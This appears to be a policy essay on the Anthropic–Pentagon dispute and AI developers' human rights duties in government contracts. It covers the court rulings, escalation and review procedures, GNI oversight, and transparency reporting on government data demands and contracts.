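The appeals court was interpreting broader wording. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that Anthropic admitted building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. Under that reading, a company that openly restricts its product can be a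 supply chain risk.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been worried about people who subvert systems by deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

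The courts disagreed partly because they were dealing with different statutes, but the judges also drew opposite conclusions about the government's motives. Henderson seems to have the better argument about what section 4713 means. Congress would hardly have needed to mention sabotage and malicious functions if any unwelcome restriction were enough.

The exclusion under section 4713 stands for now. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to hear the case, because the court had reversed rulings that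 favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed a deal containing the wording that Anthropic had refused for months, then revised the wording after protests inside and outside the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to IHRB.

As written, the revised terms were close to the limits that had got Anthropic blacklisted. The Pentagon may have cared less about the limits than about who would interpret them, or it may have objected mainly to a supplier that argued in public. Lin leaned towards the second explanation. She thought the record plausibly showed that officials would have quietly made a deal with Anthropic once they had punished it.

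OpenAI's clauses may also be weaker than they look. In an internal memo published by the news site The Information, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He had just lost the customer to OpenAI, so his opinion deserves somewhat less weight.

There seems to be no public record of anyone enforcing the revised terms. Suppose an agency runs 40,000 immigrants' messages through a model. Someone has to decide whether that is "mass" surveillance, and whether it is "domestic" if half the messages went abroad. If the agency decides both questions itself, the clause protects hardly anyone.

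Anthropic's limits had much the same weakness. The company was risking billions of dollars for two promises that it had no technical means of enforcing. It could not see the military's prompts or the risk scores that the government version of Claude gave them. The clauses still had some value, because military lawyers read contracts and a whistle-blower could point to a breach.

### What did the companies assess before signing?

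Under the UN Guiding Principles, both companies should have worked out who might be harmed before they signed anything. Anthropic had at least tested its model. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from the company's understanding of how Claude behaves, including how it fails. Such tests are useful for a decision about weapons, because a model that confuses an ambulance with a troop carrier will kill people. But they can't replace investigating the customer.

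Lin's order describes how the government vetted Anthropic for 18 months. It does not mention Anthropic vetting the government in a similar way. However, the case was about other things, and the company may have vetted the government privately.

A proper assessment would also have covered the uses that Anthropic allowed, such as offensive cyber operations, which can cut the power to a hospital. The court record doesn't show how Anthropic decided that these operations were acceptable. OpenAI appears to have done worse, since Altman conceded that it had rushed. In effect, OpenAI's critics carried out the review after the company had signed.

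IHRB praised Anthropic for insisting on a debate about these uses. It also wanted the company to adopt a public human rights policy and apply its commitments consistently in all markets and partnerships. Anthropic falls furthest short of that consistency in the surveillance clause.

### Why only Americans?

Amodei's public writing suggests a reason for the limit. In a January essay he called for a hard line against AI abuses within democracies and warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". A government can arrest its own residents, and if it can watch all of its opponents, voters may become unable to remove it. But spying on foreign states is an accepted part of defence, and a company that refused all help with it could hardly sell to a defence ministry. Anthropic may also have thought that a narrow limit was most likely to survive the negotiations.

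The surveillance clause did not prohibit the Pentagon from using Claude to read every message sent in a foreign city, but foreigners also have a right to privacy. Although the American government has long disputed that the main human rights treaty binds it outside its own territory, a company's responsibility under the UN Guiding Principles has no territorial limit.

Such a clause can leave foreigners unprotected. If Microsoft's contract had banned only mass surveillance of Israelis, Israel's Unit 8200 could have stored Palestinians' calls without breaking it. Foreigners may need the protection more than citizens do, because they can't vote out the responsible officials and a mistake about them may lead to an airstrike instead of an arrest.

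A developer could allow intelligence work against particular foreign targets and still refuse to search whole populations in any country, which is roughly what the three-part test implies. OpenAI's revised ban on "mass domestic surveillance", like Anthropic's, doesn't cover mass surveillance of people abroad.

### Questions about Venezuela and Iran

News reports linked Claude to American military operations in Venezuela and in the war with Iran. Neither use would necessarily have broken Anthropic's terms, which allowed a good deal of military work as long as Claude did not conduct lethal warfare autonomously.

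The litigation exposed an awkward episode involving an operation that Lin's order doesn't name. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a software company that supplied the Pentagon. In his memo, Michael treated the question as a sign of hostility. He identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company didn't object to it. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless cited a dispute over an overseas operation as a reason the Pentagon could doubt that Claude would perform as needed.

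The UN Guiding Principles require a company to ask questions when its product may be involved in harm. The executive did something like that, and the government used the question as part of its case against the company. Lawyers for other suppliers are presumably now aware that asking carries this risk.

Amodei also tried to reassure the Pentagon by saying that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations". This is a strange assurance from a company with a responsibility to respect human rights, because a company that never objects may not be looking for human rights harms.

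IHRB asked Anthropic to explain the reported use in Iran, and said that if the company had not known about it, it should investigate and publish its findings, as Microsoft had done. Anthropic does not appear to have published such an account. It would have struggled to write one from its own records because it can't see the military's prompts. But it could have published the questions it asked the Pentagon and its contractors, and reported whether anyone answered.

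### Should an unelected company limit an elected government?

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. It argued that only officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how the country fights its wars. It added that a supplier that can withhold a critical technology or attach conditions to it can create a risk even if it intends no sabotage. The appeals court was sympathetic, and its majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

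Anthropic accepts much of this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But a supplier can still decide what it sells, and Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers.

The objection also depends on elected officials having already decided the matter. "All lawful uses" covers everything Congress has not forbidden, including uses it never considered. If Amodei is right that surveillance law was not written for what AI can do, then Congress has not really decided whether the government may use a model to profile a whole city. A developer's public refusal at least gives legislators a reason to decide. Even a clear vote would not settle everything, because human rights exist partly to protect people from elected governments.

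The objection is stronger against a company that lets an army come to depend on its model and then judges missions case by case. If Michael described the December proposal correctly, it was uncomfortably close to this.

A developer can avoid most of the problem by settling its limits before it signs, publishing them, and helping the customer leave if the two can't agree. Anthropic did reasonably well at this, since its two limits had been in the military's terms from the beginning and the Pentagon wanted to change them.

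### Does refusal matter if a rival says yes?

OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon is evidence that one developer's refusal doesn't stop a government from getting AI elsewhere. The Pentagon had a replacement on the day it broke with Anthropic, and IHRB noted that other AI companies had also given in to the Pentagon's demands.

For the person under surveillance, one developer's refusal matters mainly through its effect on other suppliers.

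Suppose a developer refuses its government, and three rivals could do the job instead. The refusal prevents the use only if all three rivals also refuse. If each would refuse half the time, independently of the others, that happens in only one case out of eight. If the first developer's example raises each rival's chance of refusing to 80 per cent, it happens about half the time. If the government's reaction frightens the rivals and lowers that chance to 20 per cent, it happens less than 1 per cent of the time.

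Anthropic's refusal seems to have had some influence. OpenAI probably revised its terms so quickly because Anthropic had just refused the original wording, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But the punishment probably discouraged other companies from refusing. Lin thought the public example made of Anthropic was presumably aimed at other AI companies and defence contractors, and trade associations told her their members feared similar treatment.

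Refusing could make things worse if the replacement is less reliable or comes from a less careful developer. But Anthropic could have stayed only by giving up the two limits it cared about most.

### Leverage over a customer that can punish

A company that dislikes its supplier's terms can stop buying. The American government could also tell the supplier's other customers to stop, which gave it much more leverage than a company would have.

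Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they took full effect, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it with doubts. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its civilian work with the Food and Drug Administration. Reuters reported that Anthropic also complained of damage to its reputation ahead of a planned public share sale. Faced with comparable losses, a start-up with one product and six months of cash would probably have signed.

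Anthropic could resist because it had money for lawyers and a product that the government still wanted. The California court also acted quickly, blocking the measures on 26 March, less than a month after Trump's post. But in April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation under section 4713, because it thought a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

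Support from allies also helped Anthropic. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, a group of Catholic theologians and the American Civil Liberties Union supported it in the Washington case. Microsoft backed it in California, although IHRB pointed out that Microsoft builds Anthropic's products into technology it supplies to the military and had its own business to protect. The Global Network Initiative's guidelines already advise companies to seek outside help against a bad government order, and a developer could arrange such support before it refuses a sale.

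The appeals ruling is a more lasting problem. The State Department's guide recommended controls such as expiring licences and remote shutdown for sales to foreign governments. But under the majority's reading of section 4713, these controls could make a developer look more dangerous to the Pentagon, because they give the developer more power to deny the service. Anthropic lost even though it had almost no technical control over the Claude models it had delivered, and a developer that could remotely shut down its models would have had a weaker case.

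If the ruling survives, a developer that wants such controls over its own country's military will need the Pentagon to agree to them before either side depends on the other. If the Pentagon refuses, the developer may have to stay out of military work.

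## Who should decide, and how should a hard case reach them?

A developer's chief executive shouldn't make decisions about government customers alone. Somebody who doesn't profit from a government contract should be able to stop it, and only the board should be able to overrule that person. The GNI's guidelines include many parts of this arrangement but don't specify who makes the final decision on a sale.

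### What the GNI requires

The Global Network Initiative makes each member company's board responsible for strategic oversight of human rights. The board must receive and evaluate regular reports from management, though a committee of directors may help. The board or senior managers must also take suitable training and set clear instructions for when and how staff should escalate a problem.

Below the board, the company needs a human rights function that senior managers direct and actively take part in. It can be a dedicated team or, more practically for small companies, an extension of an existing one, such as privacy, compliance or public policy. Placing it in public policy is risky, because staff there are often expected to maintain good relations with governments.

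The function works from written procedures, and the company must keep records detailed enough for someone to review a decision later. Employees most likely to face problems get extra training, and the guidelines name sales and business development staff among them. These may be the most important people to train for a government contract, because an account manager will often be the first to hear that a ministry wants to connect a new database.

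Employees also need somebody to ask when they aren't sure whether a request is a problem. If they think a manager is hiding a problem, they need a separate confidential or anonymous way to report it without punishment, for instance through an ombudsman.

The guidelines require a senior manager to sign off the procedures for government demands, but not each response. A company could therefore follow the guidelines while letting a junior lawyer approve compliance with a dangerous order, if its procedures allowed that. The Global Network Initiative suggests that companies use 100 words to tell an assessor how they escalate demands. That is enough space to list the people involved, but not to show whether any of them has ever stopped the company from complying.

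### Meta, Google and Verizon

According to Anjum, the president of global affairs and the chief legal officer jointly oversee human rights at Meta, and they have formal routes for raising issues with the chief executive. Joint oversight has an advantage, since one of the two presumably worries more about relations with governments and the other about liability. But if they disagree, the decision goes to the chief executive, who answers for the company's revenue.

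Google has a Human Rights Executive Council, which is now part of its Trust & Compliance Council. At a GNI panel recorded in Digital Watch's *WS #362 Incorporating Human Rights in AI Risk Management* (2025), Google's Alexandria Walden said that the board reviews human rights risks and that the company's AI principles build on its human rights commitments. She added that this didn't mean Google was doing it perfectly. Neither account shows whether the council could stop a contract like Project Nimbus, which would be a good test of it.

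Verizon's arrangement is the most useful one for an AI developer to copy. Its human rights lawyers must review high-risk foreign demands, so a case reaches an expert even if nobody who handled it felt uneasy. They also work with other departments on the risks of new products. The weakness is that compulsory review doesn't give the lawyers a veto.

### What the frontier developers have

The older technology companies have more of this structure than the companies founded to build AI, at least in public.

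| Developer | GNI status | Public evidence of human rights oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Google, including Google DeepMind | Founding member, assessed in 2025 | Corporate policy and board review (June 2025); executive council (November 2026) |
| Microsoft | Founding member, assessed in 2026 | Promised stronger review of national security contracts and clearer escalation (June 2026) |
| Meta | Member, assessed in 2025 | Two responsible executives and a path to the chief executive (November 2026) |
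| Anthropic | Not among the companies named for 2025 or 2026 assessments | IHRB was urging it to adopt a public human rights policy (March 2026) |
| OpenAI | Not among the companies named for 2025 or 2026 assessments | Unclear |
| xAI | Not among the companies named for 2025 or 2026 assessments | Unclear |

A company missing from the assessments may still belong to the Global Network Initiative (GNI), because a new member has a year before it even assesses itself. But Anthropic presumably wasn't a member in March 2026, when IHRB recommended that it join. According to the GNI's *News & Media Releases*, the most recent company to join was AppLogic Networks, in November 2026.

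Membership wouldn't settle the matter anyway. Nokia has a council outside the sales team that can veto a government contract. None of the six developers is publicly known to have such a body, though some may have one. Anthropic evidently had some way of refusing the Pentagon, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone could have overruled Dario Amodei, or whether the company would have refused under a different chief executive.

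### An escalation path for government contracts

No developer is known to use the path below. It draws on existing practice, mainly Verizon's compulsory review, Nokia's power to deny a sale and the State Department's advice to review a customer again when circumstances change. The time limits are a judgement about what a large company could manage.

Any of these changes should start a review:

- a new agency gets access, including through a reseller
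- the customer wants a new use or a new source of data
- either side wants to remove a safeguard
- the model moves to a classified network or the customer's own servers
- the developer gives the model new tools or a longer memory
- someone credibly reports misuse, or usage jumps without explanation

The developer's own upgrades are easy to overlook because the customer hasn't asked for anything. But an agent that could only summarise files in March may be able to search other databases by June. Yang reports the argument that due diligence must be repeated as agents change in this way.

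| Stage | Who acts | What they can do | Normal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Account manager or engineer | Record the change, but not approve it | Same day |
| First review | A human rights lawyer and an expert on the model | Approve routine changes and pause the rest | 2 working days |
| Panel | Heads of human rights, legal, safety and government sales | Approve, add conditions or refuse | 10 working days |
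| Board committee | Directors whose pay doesn't depend on sales | Break a tie or overrule the panel, with written reasons | 5 working days |

This wouldn't overload the senior people. A developer with 300 government customers, each making two such changes a year, would have 600 first reviews. If the specialists settled nine in ten themselves, the panel would hear 60 cases a year, slightly more than one a week.

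The head of human rights should be able to stop a deal even if most of the panel supports it, and only the board committee should be able to overrule that objection. The chief executive could refuse a deal at any stage but couldn't approve one over the objection. These rules deliberately favour refusal, because a wrong approval may put someone in prison, while a wrong refusal usually costs the company money and the customer can go elsewhere. But refusals can also lead to deaths, as when a court has authorised a search for a bomber, so the head of government sales should be able to appeal to the same committee.

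The lopsided rule also protects refusals like Anthropic's. A committee of cautious directors might well have signed the Pentagon's contract, but this rule lets a principled chief executive refuse. It also prevents an unprincipled one from simply approving such a contract.

Anyone who objects should name the right at risk and the people who might lose it. At the GNI panel, Caitlin Kraft-Buchman of Women@TheTable called companies' ethical principles "very a la carte" compared with human rights law. If a head of human rights writes only that a contract "doesn't reflect our values", decision-makers should overrule the objection and will find it easy to do so.

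Pausing a sale is simple because the developer just holds off signing the contract. Pausing a service that is already running could hurt people, so the first reviewers should be able to freeze only the new use. Only the panel should be able to cut off the whole agency. If the model runs on an army's own network, the developer may be able to withhold only its engineers' help and the next version. The developer should not seek a right to approve individual military operations.

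A classified contract needs more preparation. At least one first reviewer, one panel member and one director must have security clearances, and the agency must agree to let them discuss the types of use with each other. Otherwise, like the team Google planned for Nimbus, they won't be able to warn the company. If the agency won't agree to this before the move, the panel has a good reason to refuse it.

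### Three days to answer

The four stages take up to 17 working days after the first report. The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic ran from a Tuesday to a Friday, so the path needs a faster version.

On Tuesday, the developer would ask for the new clause in writing and freeze the existing terms. On Wednesday, the specialists would compare the clause with the last assessment of the customer. The panel would meet on Thursday morning and the directors that evening. The developer would then have Friday to answer the customer and offer help with moving to another supplier. Two directors should be enough for a decision, in case the third is unavailable.

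Three days is enough time to confirm a limit that the company has already thought through, but not to approve a new use. Nobody can find out in that time which agencies would rely on the clause, which laws would restrain them and who might be harmed. The developer should therefore have a rule that the old limits stay in place until the review ends, so that a customer who sets a short deadline gets only a refusal.

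OpenAI would have struggled under this rule, because a two-week review might have lost it the Pentagon contract. But it had to reopen the terms almost immediately, so it saved less time than it appeared to.

The rule works only for sales. Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which could have turned the matter into a government demand. A company can't lawfully ignore a valid order while its panel finishes deliberating. The case would have to go straight to the lawyers, who could ask a court to suspend the order while the company worked out the minimum the order required.

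A fast path also can't ensure that directors resist pressure. If the government threatens measures that would cost the company billions, they may overrule the head of human rights and sign the next day, though they would have to write down why. It would help if they had rehearsed the decision beforehand, using an estimate of the losses, and agreed which limits they would keep even at that cost.

### Going outside the company

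The guidelines recommend seeking outside help against an excessive government order. A supplier negotiating a contract can use some of the same help, but each route works differently.

Courts are of little use to a company before a government retaliates, because it has no general right to sell on its own terms. They became useful to Anthropic only after the government punished it. A developer should keep records during the negotiation, including who asked for what and when, because a judge may later have to decide whether officials acted for security reasons or out of anger.

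Legislators can settle questions that a company shouldn't settle alone, such as whether an agency may combine scattered records into files on everyone in a city. The guidelines already ask members to press their home governments for better laws. A developer could tell a committee which legal gap worries it without revealing any operation. It should do so before a dispute, when its motives will look better. But a legislature will rarely act before an ultimatum expires.

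A refusal could have much more force if other suppliers joined it, which is why competition law restricts what they may agree. If three developers agree not to sell to an agency unless it accepts certain terms, they risk an unlawful boycott, however good their reasons. Each can safely publish its own limits and decide alone whether to keep them. Companies can usually also lobby together for a law that binds them all. They should have a lawyer present before they discuss a particular customer, and they shouldn't discuss prices or bids at all.

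The GNI has a confidential advisory forum for its members. Companies can also privately present a difficult case to the GNI's accountability committee as a "tabletop exercise" before their next assessment. The exercise is meant to give them timely advice on a current problem. An assessor may later check whether the company's account was accurate and whether the advice made any difference.

A developer could learn a lot this way, particularly from NGO members who know how a foreign police force behaves. But it would be describing its negotiations to a body that includes some of its competitors. Because of competition law, the GNI has a law firm review the final draft of each assessment report before the committee receives it. Contracts and legal privilege also limit what a company can share, and it can't share classified facts at all. The developer could still ask a general question, such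 as what evidence it should demand from an army that wants to remove a requirement for human approval. It would have to ask early, because a committee of volunteers from several countries is unlikely to meet within a few days.

### When the judges profit from the sale

The board committee is the weakest part of this design. Its members may not receive sales bonuses, but they probably own shares and owe their positions to other shareholders. A head of human rights could also lose their salary.

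A government does little to check an AI developer when it is also the developer's customer. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complained that a handful of executives and officials were making high-stakes decisions in private, with financial and political incentives that all favoured going faster. A Pentagon contract fits this description well, since the company wants the revenue, the officials want the capability, and the people who might be watched take no part in the decision.

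Recent American policy has left the problem to the companies. On 29 September 2026, leading AI executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment on internal controls. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. A board that approved a bad contract would be responsible for auditing its own decision.

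Some developers have proposed stronger checks. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both want legal protection for whistle-blowers across the industry. Anthropic also suggests assigning outside assessors at random. Google proposes annual audits by established firms, which would at first check whether a company had followed its own process. Meta doesn't mention external audits. Microsoft's 2023 statement ties outside testing to a licensing scheme.

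These proposals are mainly about the safety of models, but a developer could apply most of them to government contracts now. Random assignment is probably the best of them, because it would remove the conflict of interest in the GNI's system, where companies choose their own assessors. An audit like Google's would reveal that a salesperson had skipped the review, but not that a panel had followed the procedure and still approved something terrible.

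Tougher audits could also make the reviews less honest. Jhalak Kakkar of India's Centre for Communication Governance, who co-wrote that comparison, suggested at the 2025 panel that companies may look harder for problems when finding one doesn't automatically bring a penalty. This is plausible, because a lawyer who expects a regulator to read every memo will write blander memos. The developer could keep the reviewers' frank advice confidential and still let an outside assessor see every case where the board overruled them. If there are no such cases in three years, the assessor should ask whether the head of human rights has raised any objections.

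The developer could also give one seat on the board committee to an outsider who owns no shares and is chosen by a university or a human rights organisation rather than by management. One outsider can't outvote two directors, but can insist that the minutes record a dissent. The developer should fix the outsider's term in advance and make early removal difficult, or the outsider will have the same reason to go along with a decision as everyone else at the meeting.

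## What can a developer disclose about government use?

Technology companies regularly publish how many government demands for user data they receive, and OpenAI and Anthropic now do too. Companies have no similar custom of reporting their sales to governments. A developer could publish what kinds of agency it sells to, on what terms, and how often it refuses, without revealing an operation. For classified contracts, it would also need an outsider with a security clearance to check what it can't publish.

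### Counting government demands

A transparency report on government demands is mostly a table showing how many requests the company received over six months, sorted by type, and how many led it to hand over data. Content requests are for prompts and the model's responses, while non-content requests are for information such as a user's name, email address and payment details.

The two types matter because American law protects them differently. Pfefferkorn (2026) argued in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts and responses are the contents of communications, and that investigators therefore need a warrant to get them. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or its equivalent for content. xAI's policy is vaguer, calling for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

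OpenAI received 71 requests in the second half of 2024. In the first half of 2026 it received 794, about eleven times as many, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. Anthropic's latest figures, for the second half of 2025, are much lower.

| Requests received | OpenAI, Jul–Dec 2024 | OpenAI, Jul–Dec 2025 | OpenAI, Jan–Jun 2026 | Anthropic, Jul–Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 57 | 224 | 620 | 20 |
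| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 | 2 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 | 0 |
| Total | 71 | 309 | 794 | 22 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests it received, covering 84 accounts. It did so for one of ten emergency requests, which agencies make without a court order when someone's life or safety is in danger. Anthropic provided data for both of the content requests it received and for 7 of the 20 non-content requests. Neither company seems to comply automatically, but the tables don't show why some requests produced no data. A request may have been too broad, or the company may not have had the data.

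The tables also miss some of the ways a user's chats can reach a government. Anthropic encourages agencies to go directly to the customer where possible, so if the police get an employee's chats from her employer, Anthropic's table will not include them. Demands from private litigants are also separate, because OpenAI (2026) handles civil subpoenas through a different process.

Readers also cannot tell what the requests were about. Investigators have used chatbot histories in cases of arson, child exploitation, fraud and vandalism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*. The 146 content requests OpenAI received could all concern crimes like these, or some could concern a protest. Oracle (2026), a cloud company, at least distinguishes search warrants from administrative subpoenas, which an agency can issue without a judge's approval,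 and AI developers could easily do the same.

### Gag orders and notice to users

American companies may report national security demands only in broad ranges. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 demands, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. Anthropic publishes its range after a one-year delay, and for 2024 it was 0 to 99. Since both ranges start at zero, a company that received no demands reports the same range as one that received dozens.

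For the person whose data is demanded, notice matters more than any published total. In a policy that took effect on 1 January 2026, OpenAI (2025) promises to tell users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional, such as an emergency in which notice could endanger someone. If a gag order prevents notice, OpenAI tells the user once the order expires. Users who are told beforehand can hire a lawyer and contest the demand. If they are told a year later, they may already be in prison, though they can still challenge how the police got the evidence.

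Until a gag order expires, only the company can object on the user's behalf. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) asked whether OpenAI would object, and whether it had ever fought to have a gag order lifted. Neither OpenAI's table nor Anthropic's has a column for challenges to gag orders. Adding one probably wouldn't compromise an investigation.

Even less is known about governments that want to change what a chatbot tells people. In 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded to advise on content moderation, sent freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. It asked whether they had sought users' prompts or the model's responses, or had pressed AI companies to include or leave out particular facts and opinions. None provided the information, according to a Board member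 (Asare-Kyei (2026), in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*). Most said they had no such information or no relevant policy, which may be true. South Africa's communications department never replied.

### Finding whoever typed a prompt

The GNI's November 2026 account of demands on AI companies highlighted "reverse searches", in which police start with a prompt and ask who typed it. In the undercover officer's case, which concerned a single ChatGPT user, OpenAI apparently complied with the warrant by sending a spreadsheet. If OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably also find every account that asked when a march would begin.

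OpenAI's policy offers some protection, since a request must "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". Pfefferkorn wondered how the company would apply this rule to a warrant that matched many users. The number of accounts affected is probably the most useful figure in OpenAI's report, because outsiders might notice such a search from it. If one warrant returned 5,000 people who had asked about a march, the number of accounts affected by content requests would jump from 84 to more than 5,000, while the number of requests would rise by one.

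Abdalla reported that what a state can obtain depends on whether a company retains the data and can link it to a particular user. Google's experience with location data is a good precedent. Once Google began to comply with warrants for data on everyone who had been near a crime scene, such warrants grew to more than a quarter of all those it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored users' location history so that it could no longer comply.

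An AI developer that did the same would lose stored chats, and participants in the GNI discussion noted that these help make models more accurate, personal and safe. A developer that deletes everything after a week can't look back over two months of questions from someone who seems to be planning a poisoning. It could delete ordinary chats quickly and keep only those that its safety checks flag, but the police would want exactly those chats.

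A developer doesn't entirely control how long it keeps user data. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted (Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, *The Surveillance State*). Still, a developer should publish how long it normally keeps each kind of data. A user can learn more about her own exposure from that than from knowing that the company received 146 government requests for data.

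### What a developer could publish about its contracts

Transparency reports cover government demands for user data but not government contracts. A report would include a police force's demand for ten users' chats, but not the same force's licence to use the model to read ten thousand people's seized messages. Anthropic's transparency hub, last updated in July 2026, discloses that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in six months and reversed 42,000 of those bans on appeal, but neither it nor OpenAI's equivalent page has figures on government contracts.

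| What to publish | A form that protects operations | Who publishes something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies, by category | Ranges for police, military, intelligence and other customers in each region | Apparently no frontier developer |
| Permitted and prohibited uses | The wording of the contract | OpenAI in part, Anthropic in outline |
| Exceptions to the usual policy | The number of exceptions and what each allows | Anthropic gives examples but no number |
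| Contracts refused or ended | A yearly count, with general reasons | Ericsson counts deals its reviewers advise against |
| Reviews carried out | A yearly count, with results | Ericsson; Microsoft for its Israeli investigation |

The findings Microsoft published were about one customer and came after a scandal. None of the six leading developers seems to regularly publish any of these five items for all its government customers.

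A contract's wording is probably the most valuable thing to publish. OpenAI released part of its agreement with the Pentagon, including the clause that allowed "all lawful purposes", and explained that it would provide the model only through the cloud and run its own safety checks. Critics could then point out what was vague, and OpenAI later revised the terms. The Intercept (2026) quoted Altman's statement that the Pentagon's own intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service. Publishing part of the agreement doesn't seem to have endangered anyone, and it led to better terms than OpenAI had negotiated in private.

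OpenAI claims that its automatic checks let it verify that nobody crosses its red lines, so it could go further and publish, as a range, how many military requests those checks blocked each year. A high number might mean that the customer kept testing the limits or that the checks were too sensitive, and Congress would have reason to ask about either.

Anthropic is open about granting exceptions. Its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) explains that the company may adjust its restrictions for a government customer if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate. An earlier announcement gave examples of the foreign intelligence work it allowed, such as combating human trafficking and identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, which are among the most sympathetic uses an intelligence agency could have. The company later gave a blunter list, which AI Spectrum India reported as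 intelligence analysis, operational planning, cyber operations, and modelling and simulation. But a reader still can't tell how many "carefully selected" agencies there are, or whether any of them are foreign.

Reporting by category can reveal too much when the numbers are small. If a developer reports one intelligence customer in the Baltic states, a foreign spy can narrow the customer down to three countries. Using wider regions, giving ranges instead of exact counts, and publishing a year late would mostly solve this problem. The American government already lets companies publish ranges for the number of secret surveillance orders they receive, so it would have trouble arguing that a range for software licences is always too dangerous.

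Refusals are more sensitive to disclose. After the Pentagon treated Anthropic's statements to the press as evidence of hostility, a supplier might not want to announce that it has turned down a ministry. A routine annual count of refusals is less provocative than a press release because it needn't name the ministry. But counts are easy to inflate. NSO published a refusal rate for its spyware that nobody outside the company could check. A developer could count every vague enquiry from a disreputable government as a refused contract, so someone independent has to see the list of refusals behind the count.

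The developer also has to secure the right to publish before it signs, because government contracts often contain confidentiality clauses. It should tell agencies that it won't treat their contacts with it as a trade secret. India's Election Commission cited commercial confidence and trade secrets when it refused the Oversight Board's request. Those grounds are much weaker if the companies concerned don't object.

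### The GNI's middle way

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has a method for information that is too sensitive to publish. Its assessors may see a company's non-public documents under a confidentiality contract. According to the GNI's toolkit, an assessor may include non-public information in the report to the GNI's accountability committee only with the company's express permission. The company can request removals from two successive drafts of the report, and committee members may not press the assessor for anything left out. The company can also keep non-public information out of the GNI's annual report.

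In return, the assessor must tell the committee whether the access was sufficient, and must comment on every case in which information the company withheld materially affected the assessment. This rule is valuable because a company that keeps a document from the committee can't easily hide that the assessor needed it and didn't get it.

The public sees much less. When the GNI published its first full assessments, of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, it presented the cases anonymously or in aggregate. It also admitted that nobody could assess how the companies had responded to American national security requests, because the law barred them from disclosing anything about those requests (Global Network Initiative's *GNI Report Finds Google, Microsoft, and Yahoo Compliant with Free Expression* (2014)). All three still received a favourable finding. PEN America's *Tech Companies Pass Free Expression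 Stress Test, with Room for Improvement* added that the companies had withheld some trade secrets and legally privileged material, and that a verdict of compliant or non-compliant hid the differences between them.

Human Rights Watch (2014), which then had a seat on the GNI's board, thought assessors could still check whether a company under a gag order challenged excessive secrecy, protected its services by technical means and lobbied for better surveillance laws. Similarly, in a classified sale, an assessor without any clearance could find out whether the developer reviewed the agency before signing, which limits the developer asked for, whether it got a right of inspection, and who inside the company can object. These checks would have exposed the main weakness of Google's Nimbus contract, which was in its terms.

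### Could an assessor examine a classified contract?

Somebody has to see the logs to learn how an agency actually uses the model. The agency would have to agree, and the government would decide who gets a security clearance. Even a person with a clearance normally sees only what officials accept they need to know. The likely candidates are retired judges, former inspectors general and former government auditors. Most will have spent their careers working for the state, and some may trust it too much. A human rights lawyer from the country under surveillance might ask the best questions but has almost no chance of getting a clearance.

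The developer could reduce this problem by pairing a cleared assessor with an uncleared expert, who would write the questions without seeing the answers. For example, an expert who knows how a border force has treated a minority could tell the assessor to look for searches by surname or village. The assessor could then report whether they were satisfied with the answer.

The GNI's committee would have to rely on the assessor's unclassified conclusions, because its members come from several countries and include employees of other companies. The company already decides what the committee sees in an ordinary assessment, and in a classified one the agency, which has more to hide, would also decide.

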